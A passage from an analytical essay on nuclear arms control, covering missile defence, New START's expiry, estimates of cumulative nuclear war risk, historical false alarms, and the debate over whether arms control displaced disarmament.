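Green advised Americans who wanted to avoid an arms race not to react. When researchers found more than 100 new Chinese silos, he suggested asking, "Who cares how many missiles China fields?" The American deterrent would survive in any case. But he doubted that the United States could follow this advice while it promised to protect places close to China, such as Taiwan. He argued that China cares more about Taiwan than the United States does, so American leaders look to military superiority to make up the difference. The United States had the same problem when it promised to protect West Berlin during the Cold War.

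### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on a much larger missile defence, which he later named Golden Dome. It was meant to defend the country against "any foreign aerial attack", including attacks by major powers. The order also included a commitment to guarantee America's own ability to retaliate. Trump thus rejected America's vulnerability to attack but still sought to keep its adversaries vulnerable to retaliation.

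Golden Dome's stated mission now sounds more modest. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a defence against attempts to kill US leaders and attacks by rogue states. Protecting leaders fits the theory of stability reasonably well, but Russia and China have to judge the system by what it could do.

The most ambitious part of Golden Dome would be a fleet of orbiting interceptors that hit missiles soon after launch. Scoles (2026) notes in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that no such system exists yet. The fleet would have to be so large because a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, and an interceptor in low orbit spends most of its time over other parts of the world. Suppose that one interceptor in a hundred is close enough at any given moment, and that each one always hits.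 An enemy that adds ten missiles at a single base would force the United States to add 1,000 interceptors. To pass Nitze's cost test, an interceptor would have to cost less than a hundredth as much as the missile it is meant to stop.

Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (August 2026) reported that the programme had already committed nine-tenths of its funding. The programme's head has warned that it would probably end without more money from Congress, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026).

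Without waiting for Congress to decide on the American missile defence plan, Russia and China jointly called it deeply destabilising in May 2025. A year later, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, condemned American nuclear policy as irresponsible (Gulf Today, 2026). Both governments have an interest in saying so. But building new missiles to counter radars and orbiting interceptors takes years, so a cautious government has to start before it knows whether the defence will work or even be built.

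### The end of New START and the Shenzhen summit

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits.

The Associated Press reported in *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) that New START's expiry removed all caps on the two largest nuclear arsenals for the first time in more than half a century. Lewis and Stein (2026) note in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that there were earlier gaps in the limits on offensive weapons, so limits were continuous over that period only if one counts the ABM Treaty.

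Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Lewis writes that Washington never formally answered, while the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says Trump turned the offer down. In February, U.S. and Russian envoys reportedly made a handshake deal to stay within the limits for six months, but it included no inspections or definitions.

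Both countries can add warheads quickly, because many of their missiles carry fewer than they could. Under New START the US Navy disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its missile submarines, and Lewis thinks it could probably restore them. He also thinks submarines may go to sea with more warheads than before. Russia would have no way of knowing whether they had, and Schelling thought this kind of uncertainty could lead both sides to build more than they needed.

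The most recent official figures, together with Lewis's estimates for Chinese submarines and bombers, are already uneven in age:

| | Warheads in the stockpile | Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,748 (September 2023) | 659 (September 2022) |
| Russia | about 4,600 (March 2026) | 540 (September 2022) |
| China | more than 600 (March 2026) | about 492 (2025), or 642 with every launcher loaded |

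On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), committed them to "maintaining strategic stability" but did not define the term. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the sentence about nuclear war goes back to Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. It is probably the closest the leaders of all three countries have come to jointly acknowledging their vulnerability. But Reagan signed it while funding both the MX and the Strategic Defense Initiative, so it has never been a reliable guide to what governments will build.

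The leaders set no date for the dialogue and announced no negotiations. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that China still rejects three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. By early December, no talks on limits had begun.

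As a modest next step, Lewis has suggested that each president promise to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers as long as the other two do. All three countries are already under that number, and satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers without inspectors. Lewis admits that the promise would not stop China from adding warheads, but says its purpose is to gain time for talks. The Interim Agreement of 1972 also limited launchers to gain time for talks, and the United States and the Soviet Union used the time to add warheads.

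## Whether a small yearly risk can be run indefinitely

An agreement that gains time is useful if the danger will pass, but nuclear deterrence has no planned end. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman contrasts the views of two former defense secretaries. James Schlesinger said in 2009 that the United States would need a strong deterrent "more or less in perpetuity". McNamara said in a 2003 documentary that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations".

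### How the risk adds up

McNamara's view rests on three premises. Deterrence has some chance of failing each year. A failure could cause a war from which the world would never recover. Arms control can lower the yearly chance of failure but leaves both sides armed and exposed, so the chance never reaches zero. If governments keep the arrangement for long enough, it will therefore probably fail.

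The first writers on arms control knew that governments could not run a small yearly risk of war indefinitely. In *Arms Control*, Brennan wrote that the likelihood of a general war within ten or fifteen years appeared "very disturbing". Kahn doubted that the chance of an accidental war was more than 1 in 10 a year, but thought that even 1 in 100 would be unsatisfactory. He wrote that governments would eventually have to make a major change "or expect to get into a war anyway".

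Suppose the chance of failure is *p* every year. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Risk over 10 years | Risk over a century | Years until the total reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 138 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 693 |

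An agreement that cuts the yearly risk of war from 1% to 0.5% doubles the time before a war is more likely than not to have occurred. That is a large gain, even though the cumulative risk still climbs towards certainty.

The premise about recovery is the most doubtful. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) and experts on catastrophic risks. The median expert put the chance that nuclear war would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.55%, and the median superforecaster at 0.074%. They thought a war that killed at least a tenth of humanity was much more likely, at 8% and 4% (Williams, Karger and colleagues, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 2024). Most seem to have expected people to survive even a very large nuclear war. Civilisation might still never recover, but nobody can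 say how likely that is. Without this premise, the argument is about a disaster that could happen more than once, which is still a strong reason to want a way out.

### Risks that fall, vary or are unknown

The total risk of war does not have to approach certainty if the yearly risk keeps falling. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1% and each year is 2% lower than the year before, so it falls to 0.98%, then to about 0.96%. The yearly risks then never add up to more than 50 percentage points. The chance of a war is about 35% over the first century and never rises much above 39%.

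This requires the risk to keep falling towards zero. If it fell in the same way but stopped at 0.1% a year, the total risk would reach about 74% after a thousand years. Such a lower limit is plausible while the weapons exist, and their political supporters help to keep them in existence. Still, some changes have probably lowered the risk. Gavin notes that reconnaissance satellites, which arrived just as Schelling was writing about surprise attack, made a massive attack without warning much less likely.

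The risk is not the same every year, as critics of the argument often point out. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), the journalist Bob Woodward reported that an American intelligence assessment from the autumn of 2022 put the chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 50% if Ukrainian forces encircled the Russian troops in Kherson. That October, Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the danger before the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years. He thought the war had raised it to once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, that is a rise from about 1% a year to 17%.

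Variation in the yearly risk of war does not by itself lower the total risk over a century. If 95 calm years each carry a 0.1% risk and five crisis years each carry a 10% risk, the chance of a war is 46%, almost the same as if the risk had been at its average of about 0.6% every year. A few bad years can account for most of the danger, even when most years are calm.

A better objection is that the years are not independent, because governments learn from crises. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The formula does not need independence if *p* is the chance of war in a year given that none has happened yet, but then *p* may change with experience.

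Our estimate of the risk should change with experience. Suppose we think the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The chance of a war over a century is then 32%, and if the century passes peacefully, we should raise our confidence in the lower figure from 50% to 73%. Over a thousand years the chance of a war is about 55%, whereas a constant yearly risk equal to the average of the two figures would make it more than 99%. Compounding an average risk over many centuries therefore exaggerates the total when we are very unsure what the yearly risk is.

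### False alarms and a submarine

There has been no nuclear war to study, so most estimates of the risk rely partly on near misses.

On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. In a memorandum the Archive has published, officials told President Carter that a false warning had entered the computer system by mistake, and that the system had then automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed. They attributed some of the public concern to people who did not know about the safeguards.

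False alarms followed on 3 and 6 June 1980. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written on the day of the second alarm, reported that the computers had produced almost the same information as three days earlier. This time the duty officers handled the alarm without calling a full conference, but some bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. After three incidents in May and June, Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter he considered the situation "very serious".

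An official who receives such a warning has very little time to think. Early one morning, the Pentagon told Colonel William Odom, a White House aide, that a submarine had launched a missile off the coast of Oregon. It was another false alarm. Odom later said he had wondered how to use the remaining "four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*.

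The most dangerous near miss may have been at sea. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Hellman recounts a crew member's story that the captain mistook the charges for real ones, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to arm the torpedo. Someone talked him out of it. According to Nautilus, this was Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer on board. The evidence is much weaker than for the false alarms, because it depends largely on one man's memory decades later.

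Near misses can also be evidence that safeguards work. In March 1980, one of two Soviet missiles launched near the Kuril Islands seemed at first to be on a path that might reach Alaska, Canada or the tip of Oregon. Officers called a conference, established that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, and ended the call after five minutes. A White House memorandum in the National Security Archive concluded that the White House's own procedures had "worked well". This is fair, and President Carter never came close to ordering an attack during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

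A false alarm that was caught is more reassuring if several safeguards were still left. Suppose an alarm has to get past three independent checks, each of which misses one in ten. Only one alarm in a thousand would get through, but ten alarms a year would still mean a yearly risk of about 1%. The risk would be higher if the checks tend to fail together, as they may in a crisis. Officers who saw missiles on a screen in 1979 and 1980 had little other reason to expect an attack, but during the Cuban crisis they would have had plenty, and Schelling argued that frightened governments act on weaker signals. How people and machines handle false alarms in a quiet year is therefore a poor guide to how they would handle them in a crisis.

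### Hellman's estimates

Hellman, a cryptographer, has tried to estimate the probability of nuclear war from this history. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) describes an early attempt, which considered only crises involving Cuba. Hellman identified three events that could have started such a crisis: the deployment of American missiles in Turkey from 1961, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe.

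Three events in about fifty years is a rate of 6% a year. One of the three contributed to a major crisis, which gives a 33% chance that such an event will do so. Hellman estimated that a crisis of this kind would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon 10% to 50% of the time. Multiplying the three figures gives a yearly risk of nuclear use of 0.2% to 1% from Cuba alone.

One crisis out of three events is very little evidence, and the final step is a matter of judgement. Even the men who advised Kennedy in 1962 disagreed about it. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, recalled that they had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange, and Bundy put it at one in 100. According to his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy himself thought the odds of war were between one in three and even, at least thirty times Bundy's estimate.

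Hellman now prefers a rougher argument for estimating the yearly risk of a full-scale nuclear war. If the risk were 10%, the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of surviving sixty years of mutual assured destruction. If it were 0.1%, current policies could last about a thousand years before a war, which seems far too optimistic to him. He therefore puts the risk at about 1%, meaning anything from 0.3% to 3%.

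Hellman's upper limit on the yearly risk is sound. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of no nuclear war between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and 2026 would have been about 1 in 3,300. At 1% it would have been 46%, and at 0.1% it would have been 93%. The absence of nuclear war over that period nearly rules out a very high risk, but it fits 0.1% even better than 1%.

Hellman's argument for his lower limit is much weaker. He rejects a risk of 0.1% a year because he finds it implausible that deterrence could last a thousand years, but how long deterrence can last is the question in dispute. He reports that he informally polled about a thousand people and that most agreed with both limits. This shows that the intuition is common but adds no evidence about nuclear weapons. His claim that even 0.1% may be too high is better supported, since that yearly risk would add up to a chance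 of almost 10% that civilisation would be destroyed within a century.

### Expert forecasts

Williams and colleagues conducted the largest survey of expert opinion, recruiting 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters. The specialists needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. Between March and August 2024, participants answered two long surveys and explained their reasoning in writing. The median participant spent nine hours on them.

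The main question was how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. In a separate sample of 401 members of the public, the median was 10%. The table shows these forecasts, and some earlier ones, as yearly rates.

| Survey | Event | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat | 0.68% |
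| 2005, 79 security experts | A nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| 2022, 12 experts | A tenth of humanity killed | about 0.11% |
| 2022, 88 superforecasters | A tenth of humanity killed | about 0.06% |
| 2024, 110 experts | More than 10 million people killed | about 0.25% |
| 2024, 41 superforecasters | More than 10 million people killed | about 0.05% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. A single bomb counts as an attack but would probably not kill 10 million people. But people also disagreed widely about the same event. The middle half of the 2024 experts gave answers from 1% to 18.5%. If those rates continued for a century, the total risk would be between about 5% and just over 60%.

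It is hard to know whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts. Superforecasters have beaten experts in competitions, but most of the evidence of their skill comes from questions about the next one to six months. There have been no nuclear wars to check anyone's forecasts against. Most of the participants also lived in the United States or Western Europe.

At three workshops in 2024, the Carnegie Endowment gave 36 experts and forecasters imaginary crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths, and asked how likely each was to escalate from one stage to the next. For one crisis with China, their answers implied chances of all-out nuclear war that differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Because this method multiplies the probabilities of the steps, small disagreements grow quickly. If one person puts each of five steps at 10% and another puts each at 1%, their results are one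 in 100,000 and one in 10 billion.

The surveys may be more useful for comparing policies than for measuring the danger. The 2024 experts thought six measures together would halve the risk by 2045. Their favourites were a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, and reviews in which each country would look for ways its own weapons might go off by accident or mistake. They gave each only a 15% chance of adoption. According to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, participants considered a promise not to use nuclear weapons first less important.

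The median forecaster would not have changed the forecast on learning that missile submarines were becoming easier to detect, which fits badly with Schelling's case for hidden submarines. The forecasters may have doubted that detection would improve enough to matter, or thought, as Gavin does, that political conflict matters more than the weapons.

### Luck mistaken for control

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, argues that the absence of nuclear war since 1945 may be due to luck, though many people take it as evidence that governments have the danger under control. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he warned that overconfidence about managing nuclear crises is itself dangerous. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he complained that scholars had neglected luck even though political and military leaders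 had long admitted its role.

The submarine off Cuba illustrates the difference. If the crew member's story is true, whether the captain fired depended on who was on board and what they said. Kennedy's caution did not stop him, because Kennedy did not know about the torpedo, and Khrushchev did not make the decision from Moscow. A historian who knew only that the crisis ended peacefully might credit both leaders with more control than they had.

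Leaders may take greater risks if they believe they can manage a crisis. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) lists common biases that affect nuclear decisions, including overconfidence and the illusion of validity, which makes people trust a judgement more than the evidence justifies. She is particularly worried about new nuclear powers with authoritarian leaders, because fewer institutions restrain those leaders. A long peace could make such leaders careless and so raise the yearly risk.

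Hatfield's *Luck in war* contrasts McNamara's remark that both sides "lucked out" in 1962 with a claim by Donald Rumsfeld, another defense secretary, that resolve and courage decided the Cold War. Both can be true, because a country can win a long contest through resolve and still be lucky to survive it.

Pelopidas gives a good reason not to treat a peaceful record as proof of safety. But we can't work out how large the risk was just from knowing that luck mattered. Calling it lucky that the submarine's crew didn't fire the torpedo implies that they easily could have, and we don't know that. Without Arkhipov, another officer might have objected, or the captain might have calmed down. Even if the torpedo had destroyed a ship, Kennedy and Khrushchev might have stopped there.

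### Comparing deterrence with disarmament

A large total risk from deterrence is a reason to choose disarmament only if disarmament is safer, and disarmament has risks of its own. In an invented example, stabilised deterrence has a constant 0.5% risk of war a year, while disarmament has a single 5% risk while countries give up their weapons, followed by 0.1% a year. The last three rows of the table each change one of these figures.

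| Policy | Risk over 10 years | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence at 0.5% a year | 5% | 39% |
| Disarmament: 5% once, then 0.1% a year | 6% | 14% |
| Disarmament: 30% once, then 0.1% a year | 31% | 37% |
| Disarmament: 5% once, then 0.5% a year | 10% | 42% |
| Deterrence improved to 0.1% a year | 1% | 10% |

With the original figures, deterrence is slightly safer over ten years, but disarmament is much safer over a century. The totals become equal after about thirteen years, which is longer than most elected leaders stay in office. A president who cared only about the next decade and a citizen who cared about their grandchildren could choose different policies even if they agreed on all the figures.

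The choice also depends heavily on the numbers. If the transition carried a 30% risk, disarmament would take almost ninety years to become the safer policy. If arms control could reduce the risk of deterrence to 0.1% a year, disarmament would never become safer, because it would carry the same yearly risk plus the risk of the transition. Supporters of arms control therefore have a good answer if they can show that the risk will become very low and stay there, but nobody can measure it well enough to show this.

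The table counts every failure as equally bad. If a war after disarmament would be less deadly, as Bollfrass's argument suggested, disarmament may be the better choice even where the probabilities of failure are similar.

However, the risk of the transition might recur. Schelling feared a race to rearm in a crisis, and Kahn had already described in *Arms Control* how a broken agreement could lead to war. A country that had cheated successfully, or could rearm faster, might attack its rival to prevent another arms race. Kahn thought writers paid too much attention to the day an agreement collapsed and too little to the following year or two, when both sides would be rearming but neither would be fully armed.

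Suppose countries repeatedly disarm and rearm, going through four dangerous transitions in a century, with a 0.1% yearly risk of war the rest of the time. If each transition carries a 5% risk of war, the total risk over the century is 26%, well below the 39% for deterrence. At 10% each, the total is 41%, and deterrence is slightly safer.

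## Whether arms control displaced disarmament

The total risk of nuclear war depends on how long countries rely on deterrence. More than sixty years after the *Daedalus* issue, countries still have nuclear weapons, and several writers argue that arms control helped make the weapons permanent by making them acceptable.

Those who argue that arms control displaced disarmament make four claims, some with better evidence than others. They say that arms control changed the goal of nuclear diplomacy, absorbed public pressure for disarmament, gave experts and officials a stake in managing nuclear weapons, and made the great powers' possession of them seem legitimate.

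### A change of goal

In the 1940s and 1950s, diplomats and scholars proposed world government, complete nuclear disarmament and international ownership of nuclear weapons. The political scientist Kjølv Egeland argues in *The Ideology of Nuclear Order* (2021) that American officials and strategists then settled on deterrence, cautious arms control and promises to protect allies as a middle way between abolition and an uncontrolled arms race. Governments kept calling for a world without nuclear weapons, but only as a distant "vision".

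Much of Egeland's evidence comes from the five articles that Kissinger and three other retired statesmen published in the *Wall Street Journal* between 2007 and 2013. Many readers thought the articles revived the case for abolition. The four men compared abolition to the top of a very tall mountain that nobody could yet see, and recommended steps such as a ban on nuclear tests and further cuts with Russia. But they also wanted a more stable form of deterrence and money for modern weapons facilities. Egeland points out that diplomats had been promoting most of these steps, with little success, since the 1960s or earlier.

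Jonathan Schell made a more basic objection in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), before he worked out his plan for weaponless deterrence. A full-scale nuclear war might kill everyone and so prevent all later generations from being born. Schell thought governments were running this risk to preserve their sovereignty, and that they would still be doing so under arms control. He supported a freeze and deep cuts, but believed that countries would eventually have to find a way to settle disputes without war.

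Pelopidas focuses on why people stopped imagining an end to nuclear weapons. In *The Birth of Nuclear Eternity*, he disputes the idea that everyone had always expected the weapons to stay, and describes the 1960s as a decade in which political possibilities shrank. He calls the result "nuclear eternity," in which people have no picture of a world after nuclear weapons, or have one that is inconsistent or unconnected to the present.

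Pelopidas, Taha and Vaughan, in *How dawn turned into dusk*, find that policymakers' thinking about nuclear dangers narrowed again just after the Cold War. Policymakers treated Iraq's secret nuclear programme as a sign of dangers to come, but thought the break-up of the nuclear-armed Soviet Union was unrepeatable or nothing to worry about. This made new nuclear powers look like the problem and drew attention away from existing ones.

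Egeland and Pelopidas are right that the permanence of nuclear weapons was not obvious at the start. Many prominent mid-twentieth-century thinkers expected either a great many nuclear powers or some new form of world government. But if Frye was right about the disarmament talks, governments never seriously pursued abolition.

### Public pressure

Alva Myrdal led Sweden's delegation to the Geneva disarmament talks from 1962 to 1973. In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), she accused the superpowers of negotiating partly for show. Each made attractive proposals but attached conditions that the other was bound to refuse, so both could appear to want disarmament without having to disarm. She considered "arms control" a euphemism that led people to welcome agreements with little effect on the weapons.

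Critics often cite the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. An opinion article in CounterPunch (2007) calls it a betrayal of the peace movement, which almost disappeared afterwards as its remaining members turned to the Vietnam War. The treaty largely ended the fallout that had frightened the public, but the United States conducted about two-thirds of its nuclear tests after it.

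The treaty probably weakened the movement, though Vietnam would have drawn many campaigners away anyway. Public pressure later returned. In June 1982, a few months after Schell's book appeared, as many as a million people gathered in New York to protest against the arms race. Their main demand was a "freeze" on testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, which would have left both arsenals in place. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution supporting a freeze, and about three weeks later it voted to release money for the MX missile. Members of Congress could satisfy the protesters while funding a new weapon, which is close to what Myrdal had described.

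But a proposal made for show can still lead to disarmament. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the Pershing II and cruise missiles planned for Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and similar missiles. Many people, including some of his own officials, expected Moscow to refuse, and at first it did. Gorbachev later accepted the idea, and the two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

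### Experts and officials

Most American arms control experts have been physicists, engineers, economists or strategists. Nancy Gallagher argues in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that they tend to be more comfortable with technical analysis than with politics, and that this affects who enters the field and does well in it. She thinks people trained to adjust the details of deterrence are badly prepared for opponents who reject their assumptions about the enemy or about nuclear weapons. She does not accuse the experts of wanting to keep the weapons.

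Egeland goes further and argues that the institutions set up to control nuclear weapons discredit attempts at more radical change. He cites Pelopidas's finding that some senior American and Soviet officials thought their country's nuclear policy was flawed but kept quiet, because they expected someone more powerful to block any change. In the 1960s McNamara asked Congress for more nuclear weapons than he thought necessary because he feared a smaller request would not be credible.

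McNamara's behaviour shows that officials can help keep a policy going without believing in it. But he was worried about Congress, and most arms control experts would have been delighted by a smaller request.

Another of Egeland's examples is Richard Butler, a former Australian ambassador for disarmament. Butler wrote that if the nuclear powers admitted they had no intention of disarming, several other countries would start weapons programmes. Egeland concludes that Butler saw it as his task to keep up the illusion that they intended to disarm. This seems unfair, since Butler had led an international commission that called for abolition in 1996. He may have been warning the nuclear powers to keep their promise.

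Experts and diplomats have careers that depend on managing nuclear weapons, which may make them cautious. This caution is hard to distinguish from an honest belief that gradual steps are safer. The armed services and weapons laboratories have a much larger stake in keeping the weapons, and they had it before anyone was paid to study arms control.

### The great powers and everyone else

Hedley Bull had helped develop the theory of arms control, but in "Arms Control and World Order" (1976) he asked whose order it was protecting. The superpowers shared an interest in avoiding war and in staying ahead of other countries. An agreement between them could serve both purposes, so poorer and weaker countries had reason to be suspicious. According to Gallagher, Bull's American colleagues found such political questions uncomfortable and marginalized his work.

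The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 illustrates his point. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a nuclear device before 1967, and forbids every other member to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the negotiations and were at first reluctant to promise any disarmament of their own. Egeland reports that they added such a promise, in Article VI, only after several countries made clear they would not join a treaty that made them permanently second-class.

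In *The Struggle for Abolition*, Egeland (2025) thinks Article VI did almost nothing for the security of the countries without nuclear weapons, but let them describe themselves as "equal in waiting". He finds that new ideas in disarmament diplomacy have usually followed a crisis in which these countries lost faith in this bargain.

In *A History of Nuclear Haves and Have-Nots*, a largely favourable review of the book, Naomi Egel (2025) warns that linking disarmament so closely to equal status can lead people to undervalue cuts the nuclear powers negotiate among themselves. Many non-aligned governments scorned the SALT I agreements but welcomed SALT II, which never came into force.

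The claim about legitimacy has the best evidence of the four, because the inequality is written into the NPT. But countries without nuclear weapons also gained from the treaty, because a country that gives up the bomb is safer if its neighbours do the same, even if the great powers keep theirs. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do.

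### Was there a chance to lose?

Arms control could have displaced disarmament only if disarmament had some chance of happening. The displacement could plausibly have occurred in September 1961, when the superpowers endorsed general and complete disarmament just as Schelling's ideas were reaching the Kennedy administration.

On 20 September John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin issued a joint statement of principles. It called for countries to disarm in stages, each with a time limit, and for no country to gain a military advantage along the way. An international organisation would send inspectors wherever they needed to go, no country could veto their access, and a United Nations force would keep the peace.

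Five days later Kennedy challenged the Soviet Union to a "peace race" and presented an American programme, *Freedom From War* (1961), to the UN General Assembly. It called for continuous effort towards general and complete disarmament, and for specific measures to take effect as soon as possible in the meantime. In public, at least, the administration treated disarmament and arms control as compatible. A year later the new US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was still promoting general and complete disarmament in *Toward a World Without War* (1962), published in the month of the Cuban missile crisis.

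McCloy and Zorin had agreed partly by leaving out the hardest question. McCloy wanted inspectors to watch each country destroy weapons and, at every stage, to check the ones it kept. Zorin refused, so McCloy dropped the point from the statement and recorded it in a separate letter. Zorin replied that his government accepted control over disarmament but not control over armaments, which it considered espionage. Inspectors who could only watch a country destroy 100 missiles would not know whether it had 50 left or 500.

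The disagreement continued at new talks in Geneva in March 1962, to which eighteen nations were invited. The Soviet plan would have eliminated foreign bases and all means of delivering nuclear weapons in the first stage. The American plan would have cut major weapons by 30 percent in the first three years. In September Gromyko offered to let both superpowers keep a small number of missiles until the end of the second stage, and a year later he extended this to the end of the third. These missiles would have served as a deterrent while the two countries disarmed, which suggests that Soviet officials had also come to doubt that countries could safely give up their nuclear forces all at once.

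Dan Smith places the lost opportunity earlier, in 1955, when the Soviet Union accepted a Western draft and the United States then withdrew its previous positions. The withdrawal reflects poorly on the United States, but nobody then knew how to verify the abolition of nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union acknowledged in its plan.

The old dispute over inspection had also helped to wreck the talks of June 1960, before the *Daedalus* issue appeared. By September 1961 the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing and the United States was buying hundreds of Minuteman missiles. Arms control theory therefore did not destroy a workable plan, but it may have made it easier for governments to stop looking for one, because they could now point to a respectable alternative.

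Disarmament had a better chance in the 1980s. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, and that October he and Reagan discussed abolition at a summit in Reykjavik, Iceland. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on Reagan's missile defence to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. In *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, von Hippel (2026) writes that the summit nevertheless energised arms control negotiations.

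At Reykjavik, neither Reagan nor Gorbachev regarded mutual vulnerability as a satisfactory permanent arrangement. But Gorbachev demanded strict observance of the ABM Treaty, so a central achievement of arms control became one of the obstacles to an agreement. We can't conclude that they would otherwise have abolished nuclear weapons. They had not worked out how to verify abolition, and many American officials and European allies were horrified that Reagan had discussed it.

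### What Article VI requires

Article VI of the NPT commits every party, including those without nuclear weapons, to negotiate "in good faith" on an early end to the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. It sets no deadline and, as the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The NPT after New York* notes, does not prescribe what form disarmament should take, so countries that modernise their arsenals may still be within the letter of the treaty.

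The International Court of Justice read the obligation more strictly in an advisory opinion of July 1996. The General Assembly had asked the court whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges held that it would generally be illegal, but could not decide about an extreme case in which a country's survival was at stake. They agreed unanimously that countries had to negotiate disarmament in good faith and also bring those negotiations to a conclusion.

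On this reading, a government cannot satisfy Article VI by negotiating forever. But an advisory opinion is not binding, and the court did not say how long negotiations could reasonably take. A government can also say that it is willing to negotiate but its rivals are not.

In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, tried to get a binding ruling from the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed countries. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because those countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The court dismissed all three in 2016 because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided the outcome. The court has never ruled on whether any country has broken its promise to disarm.

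### The 2026 review conference

The parties to the NPT normally meet every five years to review how well they are complying with it. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

The main obstacle to agreement at the 2026 NPT Review Conference was a dispute over Iran, not disarmament. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that a single regional issue caused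 the deadlock, as in 2015 and 2022. *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (Chatham House, 2026) notes that Russia alone blocked agreement in 2022, whereas several countries were prepared to do so this time.

We can learn more about disarmament from the successive drafts than from the final deadlock. The five recognised nuclear powers agreed on very little else, but Flatoff and Kimball report that they worked together to remove specific commitments. According to the United Nations, the negotiators deleted or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and the expansion and modernisation of arsenals. They also deleted or weakened the principle that the NPT's indefinite extension, agreed in 1995, does not imply that the five may keep their weapons indefinitely.

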